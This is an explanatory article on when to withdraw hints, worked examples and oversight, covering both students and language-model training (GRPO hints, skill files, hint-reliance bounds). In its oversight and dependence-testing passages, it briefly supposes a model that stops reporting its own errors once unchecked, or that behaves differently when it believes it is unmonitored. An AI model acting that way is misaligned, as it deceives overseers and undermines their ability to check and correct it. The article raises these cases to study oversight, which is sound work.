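# When and how to withdraw scaffolding and oversight during AI training

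## What it means to withdraw support from a learner

Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do a task it cannot yet do alone, and fading is the removal of that help in steps. Both ideas come from research on how children learn. Researchers who train language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use these ideas too, because a model often practises with help that it will not have later. The help may be a hint, a worked example, a rule in the model's instructions or close monitoring of its behaviour. Researchers have to decide when to remove the help, and removing it also tests what the model has learned.

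In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected hard maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, failed in all 128 attempts. They then gave the model the opening of a written solution and told it to continue. One problem asks for the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions, each built from neighbouring numbers in a circle. Its opening names the sum, restates the goal as finding the sum's maximum, and proposes a first sequence of numbers to try. For each problem, the researchers tested openings of several lengths and kept the shortest one that led to at least one correct answer. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead used fixed shares, giving the first half of each solution and later only the first quarter. With that quarter, a model can sometimes finish a problem that it fails without help.

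Training on the hinted version may teach the model to solve the problem alone, or only to finish solutions that someone else has started. The two outcomes can look the same as long as the hint stays in the prompt.

### Origins in the study of tutoring

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term scaffolding and defined it as a process that lets a novice reach a goal "beyond his unassisted efforts". In the study, a tutor worked with 30 children aged three, four and five as they built a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. According to *Scaffolding Analysis* (Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, 2004), each child first played freely for five minutes. The tutor then showed how pairs of blocks fit together and pointed out important features. After that, the tutor helped as little as possible, and only when the child got into difficulty or stopped.

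Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* lists the tutor's six functions: winning the child's interest, simplifying the task, keeping the child on course, marking the features that matter, containing frustration, and demonstrating. Hendrick counts three of these as motivational. Those three have no clear counterpart in a language model, which attempts a problem as many times as the training program specifies. The other three, simplifying, marking and demonstrating, carry over more easily.

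Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 lecture, describes five levels of help that a tutor can give with the blocks, from least to most: a general remark ("you have a go"), a specific suggestion, a suggestion with pointing, a choice between two alternatives, and a full demonstration. The tutor immediately gives more help when the child fails, and gives less the next time when the child succeeds. A 1978 experiment with 32 children appeared to show a very large benefit from this rule. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and found that children taught this way did no better when working alone than children taught in three less responsive ways. The rule is plausible, but AI developers cannot treat it as established.

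Many accounts tie scaffolding to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and his "zone of proximal development", the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance from an adult or a more able peer. Two children who score the same alone may have different zones, and Vygotsky thought what a child could do with help was more relevant to teaching. Wood and colleagues did not originally cite him. According to Hendrick, later readers joined the two ideas after *Mind in Society*, a collection of Vygotsky's writings, appeared in English in 1978. By analogy, a problem that a model fails alone but solves with a short hint lies inside its zone.

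In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) argues that help counts as scaffolding only if it eventually fades. He calls permanent help, such as that provided by much computer software, "distributed intelligence", because the person and the tool accomplish the task together and it may make no sense to ask what the person could do alone. Sherin and colleagues add that any statement about scaffolding compares a situation with the help to one without it, and that the analyst has to say which is the base. A calculator is a scaffold only if the student will one day work without it.

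Support for a model is any help or supervision that it has in training but will not have, or is not meant to have, later. This includes a hint that no user will supply, but not a search tool that every user will have.

### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It writes by picking tokens one after another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and then usually train it further by imitation and by trial and error.

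Training a model by imitation is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or another model, and adjust the model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The model gets no feedback on its own answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Training is on-policy when it uses rollouts that the model itself has just produced.

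Both Qu et al. and Li et al. used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each rollout against the others on the same task. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update therefore makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Some versions also divide these differences by the spread of the scores.

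If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The main reason for putting hints into reinforcement learning is to get some correct attempts on problems where all would otherwise fail. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) found that the model had no correct answer in four attempts for 25.56% of about 8,000 training problems, and that the error rate fell as the hints came closer to a full solution.

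Developers could instead mix in easier problems and hope that the skill carries over. Sherin and colleagues quote an older distinction that applies here, between shaping, which simplifies the task, and scaffolding, which keeps the task constant and simplifies the learner's part in it. Qu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their hard problems. Training on those problems alone, without hints, brought the success rate on a single try to 13.6%, because the model sometimes succeeded by luck and training built on those successes. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, the rate was only 2.2%, because the easy problems drew the training towards what the model could already do. Adding hints for the hard problems to that mixture brought the rate back up to 14.0%.

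### Four kinds of support

Hints and partial solutions are specific to one task. A hint need not contain any of the solution's text. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three levels of hints, from a pointer to the key concept up to substantial guidance, none of which may reveal the final answer. Developers remove this kind of support by deleting the text from the training prompt, shortening it, or including it in fewer prompts. Qu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted copies of each problem, so their model practised without the hint throughout training.

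In many tasks, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer (written reasoning) or is given a rule or strategy that stays in the prompt from one task to the next (a standing instruction). In *AutoScaffold*, for example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a second model write strategies for a whole class of tasks and adjust how often they appeared in training. Removing these supports means training the model to answer without the steps, or to follow the rule without seeing it. If that works, the skill or rule has moved from the prompt into the weights, which is called internalisation. Written steps also serve as working space, so a model that loses them may lose room to compute as well as information.

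Demonstrations are complete examples of someone else's good performance, most often used as targets for supervised fine-tuning. Developers withdraw them by ceasing to train on them and letting the model learn from its own attempts. The prompt need not change, and the effects of the imitation, good or bad, stay in the weights. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to imitate full human solutions to the hard problems, it solved 2.0% of them on a single try, compared with 13.6% after plain reinforcement learning. They attribute the damage to the difference between how humans write solutions and how the model reasons.

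Oversight means checking a model's conduct and rewarding, penalising or correcting it on that basis. Developers withdraw it by checking a smaller share of the conduct, by checking less closely, or by stopping. The prompt may stay the same while the consequences change. Other supports mostly help a model do things it otherwise couldn't, while oversight more often determines which of its abilities it uses. For example, a model that stops reporting its own errors once nobody checks still has the ability to report them. Findings about hints therefore need separate confirmation before anyone applies them to oversight. A workplace inspector is also a closer human comparison than the tutor with the blocks.

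### Performing with help and learning from it

Performance in training shows what a learner does with support. Learning is what remains after the support is withdrawn, so it is measured by unsupported performance. Any drop in performance at that point measures how much the learner depends on the support. Pea illustrates the danger of confusing supported performance with learning using Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count and do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner.

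Qu and colleagues compared two versions of an instruction for training a model with a partial solution as a hint. The standard version was to study the hint, identify the steps already there and complete the work. The modified version prohibited repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the hint. The model trained with the modified version solved more problems with the hint but did worse without it.

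They explain the result by overlap between hinted and unaided work. Under the standard wording, the model often goes back over the hinted steps, so it practises from points it could also reach unaided. Under the modified wording, it practises only what follows the hint, starting from a point it may never reach alone. Solutions to the inequality problem fit this explanation. Without the hint, the model trained with the standard wording still used some of the hint's ideas, while the model trained with the modified wording took a different and shallower route. The experiment covers one small model and two wordings, and the comparison of solutions rests on a single problem. It still shows that a change in training can raise performance with support while lowering performance without it, so a developer who checked only the hinted scores would have picked the worse version.

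Persistence, which means that a behaviour continues after the support is removed, requires two separate tests. One is done as soon as the support is removed. Li and colleagues did this by training a model with partial solutions and evaluating it without them. The number of problems that the model could not solve in 32 attempts fell from five to two on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from six to three on the 2025 competition.

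The other test comes after further training, because developers rarely stop at one round, and later rounds adjust the same weights for other purposes. A model might keep explaining its answers when developers remove the instruction to do so, then stop after a later round that rewards only short correct answers. Performance may also drop when support is removed, then recover as the model practises without it.

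### Removing too early and too late

Withdrawing support too early leaves the learner with tasks it always fails. Under GRPO, those tasks then stop contributing to training, however long it runs. If oversight ends while bad conduct is still common, later training may reward that conduct wherever it raises the score.

Support that stays too long can also stop the learning, because a model learns as little from a group of attempts that all succeed as from a group that all fail. Zhang and colleagues also warn that strong help lets a model succeed without learning to do the task on its own. Li and colleagues compared two runs of 2,000 training steps and tested both models without hints. The model that saw half of each solution throughout averaged 60.3% across five mathematics benchmarks, while the model whose hints shrank to a quarter after 100 steps averaged 63.3%. Reducing the hints further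 to none brought no gain, so the comparison favours less help but doesn't show that all help had to be removed.

Unchanging help can be worse than none. On simulated household tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a fixed set of published strategies during training, and it finished 8.1 points below a model trained without any. Those strategies came from another project, so a poor fit may account for part of the gap.

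Nobody has a general rule for when to withdraw support. A quarter of a century after the block study, Wood admitted that he could not say in advance how long a tutor should let a particular learner struggle before helping. Developers tend to notice at once if they remove support too early, because rewards fall towards zero, but if they remove it too late, scores can remain good and the mistake can go unnoticed until somebody tests the model without the support.

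## What experiments with students show about fading help

Psychologists have studied fading most closely with worked examples, which are problems printed with every solution step and the final answer. In a faded sequence, students first study a complete example, then get similar problems with more and more steps left blank, and finally solve a whole problem alone. These experiments are the closest human parallel to putting partial solutions in a model's prompt, because in both cases the help is solution text that researchers can remove piece by piece. Students take the final test without any worked steps, so their scores measure unsupported performance.

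### Removing the steps of a worked example

Earlier experiments had mostly used example-problem pairs, in which students study a complete example and then solve a similar problem on their own. Students taught this way learned more than students who only solved problems. In *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000) objected that the pairs move students too abruptly from reading to independent work, and they tested fading as a more gradual transition.

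The first experiment compared two ninth-grade physics classes in the lowest track of the German school system. The students calculated the cost of running electrical devices, such as a melting furnace in an aluminium factory. Each class worked through four problems of three steps each. The 20 students in the fading class saw all three steps of the first problem, two steps of the next, then one, then none. The 15 students in the other class worked through two pairs, each made up of a fully worked example and a problem to solve without help. Students in both classes had to supply six of the twelve steps, so the amount of practice cannot explain a difference between them.

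The students took the test two days later. On problems with the same structure as the practice ones but a new story and new numbers (near transfer), the fading class averaged 79% and the other class 62%. On problems with a different structure (far transfer), such as working back from a refrigerator's yearly cost to its power, the averages were 36% and 21%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in classes this small. One researcher taught both classes and knew which result the team expected, and the students were not randomly assigned to the classes.

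A laboratory experiment with 54 psychology students in Mississippi avoided both weaknesses. The students learned probability from a computer and were randomly assigned to fading or pairs. The fading group again scored higher on near transfer, 54% against 44%. It scored slightly lower on far transfer, 39% against 43%, but that difference was not significant.

During practice, students in the fading group got 66% of the blank steps right, compared with 52% in the other group. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the fading group's advantage on near transfer almost disappeared, so they concluded that fading helps by preventing errors during practice. The adjustment is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because students who understand more will make fewer errors and score higher on the test.

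Errors also hinder learning less for a student than for a model. The students in these experiments saw the correct step after each attempt, right or wrong, but a model training with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Early help may therefore matter more for a model than for a student, though for a different reason.

### Which steps to remove first

The physics class had backward fading, which removes the last step first, while the psychology students had forward fading, which removes the first step first. Giving a model the start of a solution and having it finish the rest matches backward fading. Li and colleagues faded backward on a fixed schedule when they cut their hints from the first half of each solution to the first quarter.

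Studies disagree on whether it matters if the first or the last solution steps are removed first. *Optimizing Worked-Example Instruction in Electrical Engineering* (Moreno, Reisslein and Ozogul, 2009) reviews a 2002 experiment by Renkl's group in which both orders beat example-problem pairs on near and far transfer, and backward fading, which removes the last steps first, had the stronger effect on far transfer. In a 2004 study by the same group, the order made no difference, and students learned most about the principles behind whichever steps they had to fill in themselves. If that holds for models, a model that is always given the start of a solution will get little practice at finding one. Mixing in copies of each problem without hints, as Qu and colleagues did, is one way to provide that practice.

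Moreno and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 232 students in an introductory engineering course. After one worked example, the students had three practice problems on parallel circuits. They were given backward fading, forward fading, or problems where they solved every step from the start. The backward-fading group did worse than both other groups on near transfer, and the groups did not differ on far transfer. The group without fading solved nine steps and the fading groups only six, but that difference cannot explain why forward fading beat backward fading.

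The material was easy, and more than 60% of the students had perfect near-transfer scores. Moreno and colleagues suspect that backward fading held back students who were ready to start solving problems. They cite research on learning sequences of movements. For hard sequences, adding one movement at a time from either end works better than practising the whole. For easy ones, practising the whole or building up from the beginning works better than building up from the end.

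### Getting students to apply a method to different problems

The experiments from 2000 produced reliable gains only on problems that closely resembled the practice problems. Renkl and colleagues argued that students need to know why each step follows to solve a problem with a different structure, and that they can fill in blanks correctly without working this out.

Fading can be combined with self-explanation, in which students explain the reasoning behind a solution to themselves. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, tested this by asking students to identify the principle behind the worked steps as the other steps faded. Across two experiments, the combination produced medium to large gains on near and far transfer and took no extra time.

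Results from one group in the engineering experiment support the same conclusion. When students in this group got a blank step wrong, the program took them back to the original worked example, highlighted the matching step, and let them try again. They did better on near and far transfer than students who had the same backward fading but received only an explanation and the correct answer. The extra attempt may account for part of the gain, and far-transfer scores were fairly low throughout the experiment.

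A developer who removes the hints and tests a model on problems much like the training problems measures only near transfer. A good score doesn't show whether the model can use the method when the steps come in a different order or start from different information.

### Why the same help can aid novices and hinder experts

Cognitive load theory is the usual explanation for why worked examples help. It starts from the limits of human working memory and divides the demands of a lesson into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, germane load is the effort of understanding it, and extraneous load is effort that adds nothing to learning.

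A novice who has no method for solving a circuit problem has to keep the known values and the goal in mind, compare them, and search for a step that brings them closer together. This search can use up working memory and leave little for noticing the general method, even if the student eventually finds the answer. A worked example removes the search. Fading then brings back problem solving gradually, as the student learns rules that make each step easier.

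Likourezos and Kalyuga summarise research showing that worked examples help novices more than attempting problems with little guidance does (the worked-example effect). As students become more expert, this advantage can disappear or turn into a disadvantage (the expertise reversal effect). A student who already knows a step gains little from reading it again and loses a chance to practise it.

The best speed of fading also seems to depend on how much the student already knows. In one of the experiments that Moreno and colleagues review, students studied circuits with slow fading, fast fading or an immediate switch to solving whole problems. Students with little prior knowledge did best with slow fading, while those with more did best with fast fading or the immediate switch. In another experiment, students with high prior knowledge scored lower on near transfer after backward fading than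 after example-problem pairs.

Researchers have more evidence for this pattern than for its explanation. Moreno and colleagues asked students to rate how difficult the lesson felt, as a measure of cognitive load. The groups' test scores differed, but their difficulty ratings did not.

The cognitive load explanation does not transfer directly to language models, which have no working memory of the human kind. The same pattern could still appear, because a hint that is useful early in GRPO training may later make every rollout succeed, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. A developer can detect this from success rates.

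### Fixed and adaptive fading

If the right amount of help depends on the learner's current knowledge, adaptive fading should work better than fixed fading. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared the two among 65 first-year high-school students learning to calculate the resistance of parallel circuits. Each student had 20 minutes to practice on up to eight three-step problems.

In the fixed condition, students saw two complete examples, then two problems with one blank step, two with two blank steps, and two with all three steps blank. In the adaptive condition, they saw one complete example and then a problem with one blank step. If a student filled in all the blanks correctly, the next problem had one more blank. If the student got a step wrong, the next problem showed that step worked out.

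On test problems like those in the lesson, the adaptive group averaged 94.9 and the fixed group 86.8. Almost all of the gap came from students with lower school grades, who averaged 94.6 with adaptive fading and 77.1 with fixed fading. Students with higher grades scored about 95 under either method, so close to the maximum that the test had little room to show a benefit for them. On problems with a different structure, the adaptive group averaged 20.2 and the fixed group 6.9. The adaptive group also spent about two minutes less on practice.

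Besides receiving adaptive fading, students in the adaptive group had to start solving steps one problem earlier, and they studied about ten worked steps on average rather than twelve. Part of the benefit could have come from starting sooner. The test was also in the same session as the lesson, so it could not show whether the advantage lasted.

Further evidence comes from experiments with Cognitive Tutors, programs that set problems, give feedback and hints, and continually estimate which skills a student has learned. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues addressed the objection that worked examples seem effective only when compared with unsupported problem solving. They added faded examples to a Cognitive Tutor, which already gives students a good deal of help. In one experiment, students using this version reached a comparable level of skill in less time than students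 using the standard tutor.

*Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, a project page by Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues, lists two geometry studies that included both types of fading. In each study, the adaptive version removed worked steps according to how well each student answered and explained them. One study, at a Pennsylvania high school, had 51 students in three groups. On a delayed test, the adaptive group scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than the group using the standard tutor. This is a large difference, but the comparison included only 22 students.

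The other study took place in a laboratory in Freiburg with 57 students. The adaptive group did better on transfer than the other two groups combined, on both the regular test and a later one. This comparison groups fixed fading with ordinary tutored problem solving, and the Pennsylvania comparison leaves out the fixed-fading group, so neither isolates the effect of adapting the schedule. Two other laboratory studies in the project, with 45 and 62 students in Pennsylvania, compared fixed sequences of faded examples with problem solving and found no overall difference in test scores or time.

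Adaptive fading therefore has some support, mainly from small studies of short geometry and circuit lessons. Smit and colleagues' much larger repetition of the block experiment found no benefit from adjusting help to each child's last success or failure. Adjusting help to performance can still go wrong, for instance when one lucky answer is counted as mastery of a step.

### What happens across many studies

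*Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis that puts 333 outcomes from 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics on a common scale and combines them. The average effect of scaffolding was 0.46 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with scaffolding scored higher than about 68% of students without it.

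The effect did not differ reliably by whether the scaffold changed during the lesson or by what triggered the change. Belland (2017) gives the figures below in the book chapter *Computer-Based Scaffolding Strategy*. The last three rows regroup the outcomes from the first three by what triggered the change. The interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| How the scaffold changed | Outcomes | Average effect | 95% interval |
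|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help only faded | 12 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Help only increased | 62 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Help both faded and increased | 43 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Help stayed the same | 216 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Change based on performance | 63 | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| Change on a fixed schedule | 13 | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Change chosen by the student | 41 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |

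Two earlier analyses were less favorable to fixed fading than the 2017 figures, in which fixed schedules have one of the two highest averages in the table. In *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, Belland, Walker and colleagues (2014) analyzed 97 outcomes from 35 studies and found that changing scaffolding based on students' performance had larger effects than fixed fading. In *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education*, Belland, Walker and colleagues (2015) found larger effects in studies with no fading than in studies with fixed fading, and advised designers to avoid fixed fading.

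The simplest explanation is that there were too few studies of fixed schedules for a stable estimate. Even the full analysis had only 13 such outcomes, and one experiment can contribute several, so there may have been even fewer experiments. A few new results could move the average a long way. The 2014 paper said that its early estimates should be fairly accurate and that adding studies should only make them more precise. But the estimate for fixed fading changed from indistinguishable from zero to clearly positive.

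The small numbers also limit what the 2017 result can show. The interval for scaffolds that only faded runs from 0.38 to 0.87, so fading could be slightly worse than unchanging help or much better. The analysis gives no good reason to prefer either, but it doesn't show that they are equal.

Comparisons across studies are also hard to interpret, because each outcome compares students who had a scaffold with students who did not. If one experiment used a faded scaffold with university students and another used an unchanging one with schoolchildren, a difference in their effects could come from the students, the subject or the test. Reisslein and colleagues tested fading much more directly by giving students in one school the same material and varying the fading rule, though their experiment covered one short lesson.

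The categories are broad. Many of the scaffolds that the analysts counted as performance-based were part of tutoring programs in which students could also ask for hints. The meta-analysis covers open-ended problems. In one study, high-school students first had sentence openings to complete, then a simple prompt to describe their sources, and finally no prompt. Removing one such prompt may matter less than removing a step from a three-step calculation.

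The worked-example experiments therefore don't contradict the meta-analyses. Fading solution steps can help novices learn a fixed procedure, even though fading in general has no established advantage over leaving the help in place. AI developers have a separate reason to remove hints, since the model will have to work without them, but the research on students doesn't settle whether to remove hints gradually.

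### Practising with an AI tutor and then losing it

Worked-example studies usually give every group some practice at solving steps alone. An AI tutor that answers questions on demand can remove that practice altogether. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics and then took an exam without outside help.

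One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used a version with safeguards, instructed to give hints designed by teachers and not to reveal the full answer. A third practised without AI. On the practice problems, students using the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students using the safeguarded version scored 127% higher.

On the exam, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards largely removed this harm, but students who had them did not do noticeably better than those without AI, despite much higher practice scores. Both tutors would have looked successful if judged by practice scores alone.

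The comparison with students who never had help shows whether the help reduced learning. A drop from practice to exam shows dependence, but a student who depends on help can still have learned more than one who practised without it. Here the students with the ordinary version did worse on the exam than those who never had help, so the help had displaced some learning. Developers can make the same comparison by training a second model without hints and testing both models unaided.

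Bastani and colleagues removed the AI abruptly in both groups, so their experiment does not test fading. It does show that whether removal does harm can depend on the type of help. The students who got hints still had to produce much of the solution, while those with the ordinary version could ask for the answer and copy it.

### Deciding when to give help

Koedinger and Aleven (2007), who worked on Cognitive Tutors, asked how a learning environment should balance giving and withholding help. They called this general problem the assistance dilemma. Students may get stuck or practise mistakes without help, but a tutor that gives it may do the work they needed to do themselves. The paper left the question open.

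According to the theory behind Cognitive Tutors, a complex skill is a large set of small rules that students can learn separately, and unproductive practice gets in the way of learning them. The theory therefore favours early help. A stuck student can press a button for a hint, then press it again for more detailed hints until the program gives the solution. This relies on students to ask for help only when they need it, but Belland cites Koedinger and Aleven's observation that some students press the button repeatedly until they get the answer.

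Other evidence suggests that some initial struggle helps. Renkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which students learning to calculate interest tried each problem before seeing a worked example of the same type. These students studied the examples more actively and learned more than students who saw only examples. The researchers suggested that students learn from a failed attempt which part of the solution they need to look at. The comparison group solved no practice problems, so the benefit may have come from the practice rather than from putting it first.

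A tutoring program described in Belland's chapter uses a simple compromise with four levels of help: none, a hint, an example and the answer. Students start with a hint. If they answer correctly, the program removes the hint, and if they answer wrongly, it gives them an example. This rule doesn't require a theory of the ideal amount of help, but the program must have a reliable way to tell when a student can manage with less. A correct answer given with a hint is weak evidence of that, because the hint may have supplied what the student didn't know.

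## Measuring dependence before anything is removed

Developers can measure a model's dependence on its support without changing how they train it. They hold out some tasks and, at intervals during training, test the model on them with and without the support. This gives two performance curves, one with support and one without. The gap between the curves at any point in training is the model's dependence at that point.

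### Testing with and without the support

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, used this test while training a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The support consisted of skills, which are files of written advice in the model's prompt. The advice for heating tasks, for example, is to pick up the exact object named in the task before using the microwave. The researchers matched each file with held-out tasks of the same type. Every ten training steps, they measured success on each group of tasks under both conditions and called the difference helpfulness:

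helpfulness = success rate with the skill − success rate without it

Keeping the task groups separate is useful because an average can hide opposite changes. In one variant of the training, the average score was 0.8 points higher without the skills than with them, but success was 25.4 points lower on cooling tasks and 10.3 points higher on tasks with two objects.

A small difference alone doesn't show whether a model hardly needs the skills or hasn't yet learned to use them. Before any training, the skills raised the model's success on heating tasks only from 3.1% to 5.5%, and on all tasks from 17.6% to 23.8%. The model had not yet learned to use the advice, and it failed most tasks with or without the skills.

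Helpfulness then rose and later fell again in every group of tasks. Lu and colleagues say it rose as the model learned to use the skills, and fell as the model learned to work without them while the researchers cut the number of skills in the prompt. The two curves broadly support this explanation. Success with the skills climbed faster at first, and success without them caught up near the end, when the averages were 86.3% and 87.9%.

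A gap can also close because supported performance falls, for instance if a model gets less practice using the help and becomes worse at it. Developers therefore need to measure the levels of supported and unsupported performance as well as the gap between them. If both levels are low, the model can't use the help yet, and if both are high, it probably no longer needs it.

### What can distort the comparison

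*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) also makes the comparison inside each training update, by giving the skill to some of the attempts at a task and withholding it from the others. Such estimates are noisy. If eight attempts are split evenly, one lucky success moves the difference by 25 percentage points. *SKILLC* therefore uses separate validation tasks to decide when to retire a skill, and averages each new measurement with earlier ones.

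Dependence is still hard to measure on tasks that the model nearly always solves, because there is little room for a difference to appear. On the simplest household tasks, which involve moving a single object, Lin and colleagues' model scored 88.5%, compared with 100% for a model trained by the SKILL0 method. They attribute such losses to their method retiring a skill too early when the signal is weak, and the method never brings a retired skill back. On tasks with two objects, where the signal was stronger, their model scored 88.9% and the SKILL0 model 55.5%.

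Another version of the test follows particular tasks over time. *SkillScaffold* (2026) selects training tasks on which skills helped at an early stage, then tests later versions of the model on them with the skills switched off. Success without skills rose by 29.6 points on ALFWorld, 65.0 on a simulation of science experiments and 16.6 on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. It rose by 19.7 points in a simulated online shop, but that could be due to chance. The model had practised all these tasks, so the gains may not extend to new ones. Some tasks will also have been selected because the model was unlucky on them at the early stage, and results on those would improve on a second test without any learning.

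The limit on how much a model may write can also distort the comparison. Without a hint, a model may need more tokens and run out before it answers. Suppose it finishes 90% of its attempts with the hint and 60% without, and two-thirds of its finished attempts are correct in both cases. It then scores 60% with the hint and 40% without, and the whole difference comes from unfinished attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found similar effects when comparing 20 models with their versions before reinforcement learning. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from how often the models finished. That comparison did not test hints, but evaluators can check for the same problem by recording the share of attempts finished with and without a hint.

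The paired test also doesn't show whether the help was worth giving. Testing that requires a second model trained without the help. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with hints that described the physical setup. During training, the share of setup claims that the model stated rose from 55% to 92%. But on 87 hard held-out problems, working without hints, it scored just 0.01 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than a model trained without them. The interval for that difference ran from −0.01 to 0.03. The hinted training was a single short run, so a small benefit may have gone undetected.

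A test for dependence on oversight would compare a model's behavior in runs that look monitored with its behavior in runs that don't. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well in both.

### Hint reliance

Two hints can both raise a model's success rate on a problem from zero to 50% while leaving the model very different amounts of work. If the problem requires factoring an expression, one hint might suggest factoring and the other might write out the factors. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure to distinguish such hints, as part of a training method called HiLL.

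A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text it wrote for a different prompt. Xia and colleagues take a correct solution that the model wrote with the hint, and compute its probability with the hint in the prompt and with the hint deleted. The solution's reliance is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It is zero if the solution is equally likely either way, and about 0.7 if the hint makes it twice as likely. The average over the correct hinted solutions is the hint reliance, ρ, for that problem and hint.

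Reliance is tied to the success rate with the hint, p_h, and the success rate without it, p. The probability of any correct solution with the hint is p_h multiplied by that solution's share of all correct hinted solutions. For example, if half of the hinted attempts are correct and one particular solution makes up a tenth of those, its probability is 0.05. Without the hint, its probability is p multiplied by its share of the correct unhinted solutions. Dividing the one by the other and taking logarithms gives:

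log(probability with hint / probability without) = log(p_h / p) + log(share with hint / share without)

The next step is to average both sides over the correct hinted solutions. The left side becomes ρ. The term log(p_h / p) stays as it is, because it is the same for every solution. The average of the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Writing it as D gives the identity:

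ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

D is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h / p). Rearranging this gives a lower limit on success without the hint:

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

Suppose the model solves a problem half the time with a hint. If the reliance is 0.5, it is guaranteed to solve the problem at least 30% of the time without the hint. If the reliance is 2, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 7%.

However, a model with high reliance may still succeed without the hint, because a hint can change the model's method without changing its success rate. For example, a problem might have two correct methods, each of which the model always writes out in the same words. With the hint, the model succeeds half the time, always by factoring. Without the hint, it also succeeds half the time, but uses factoring in only a tenth of those successes. The reliance is then about 2.3, which guarantees a success rate of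 at least 5% without the hint, although the true rate is 50%.

### How far the bound can be trusted

The bound describes the current model. Both probabilities come from the same weights, which the next training update will change. Xia and colleagues expect the model to learn more that it can use alone from solutions with low reliance, which is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it.

The measure is also awkward to use on the problems where developers most want hints. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts alone and half the time with a hint, total reliance must be at least log(500), or about 6.2. For any one problem, the success rate without a hint, p, is the same whatever the hint, so hints that raise success more also tend to have higher reliance, and penalising reliance partly penalises hints for being effective.

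In practice, Xia and colleagues divide the reliance of each solution by its length in tokens, so that solutions don't score high merely for being long. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, a total of 6.2 becomes about 0.006. This average is convenient for ranking hints, but the bound no longer holds for it. Putting 0.006 into the formula would give a success rate of at least 49.7% for the model alone, when the true figure in this example is 0.1%. Averaging can also hide a decisive step that the model would never have found alone, because hundreds of tokens that it would have written anyway bring the score down.

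### Testing reliance in training

The case for the practical version therefore rests on experiments. In HiLL, when the learner fails a problem in all eight attempts, a second model is given the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four candidate hints. The learner then tries the problem eight times with each valid hint. A hint gets a high reward if it is likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong attempts, which GRPO needs, and the correct attempts have low reliance per token. The learner trains on the attempts from the best hint.

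To test the reliance penalty, Xia and colleagues removed it and rewarded hints only for producing mixed results. The table gives average scores without hints on six math problem sets and two general benchmarks of science and other knowledge.

| Training | Llama 3B, maths | Llama 3B, general | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 7B, general |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
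| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

The penalty added 0.9 and 1.5 points in mathematics, and 0.8 and 1.8 on the general benchmarks. These gains are small, and the results table has no error ranges. For Llama, the version without the penalty did slightly better on two individual benchmarks. On the smaller model, most of the gain over plain GRPO came from having suitable hints at all.

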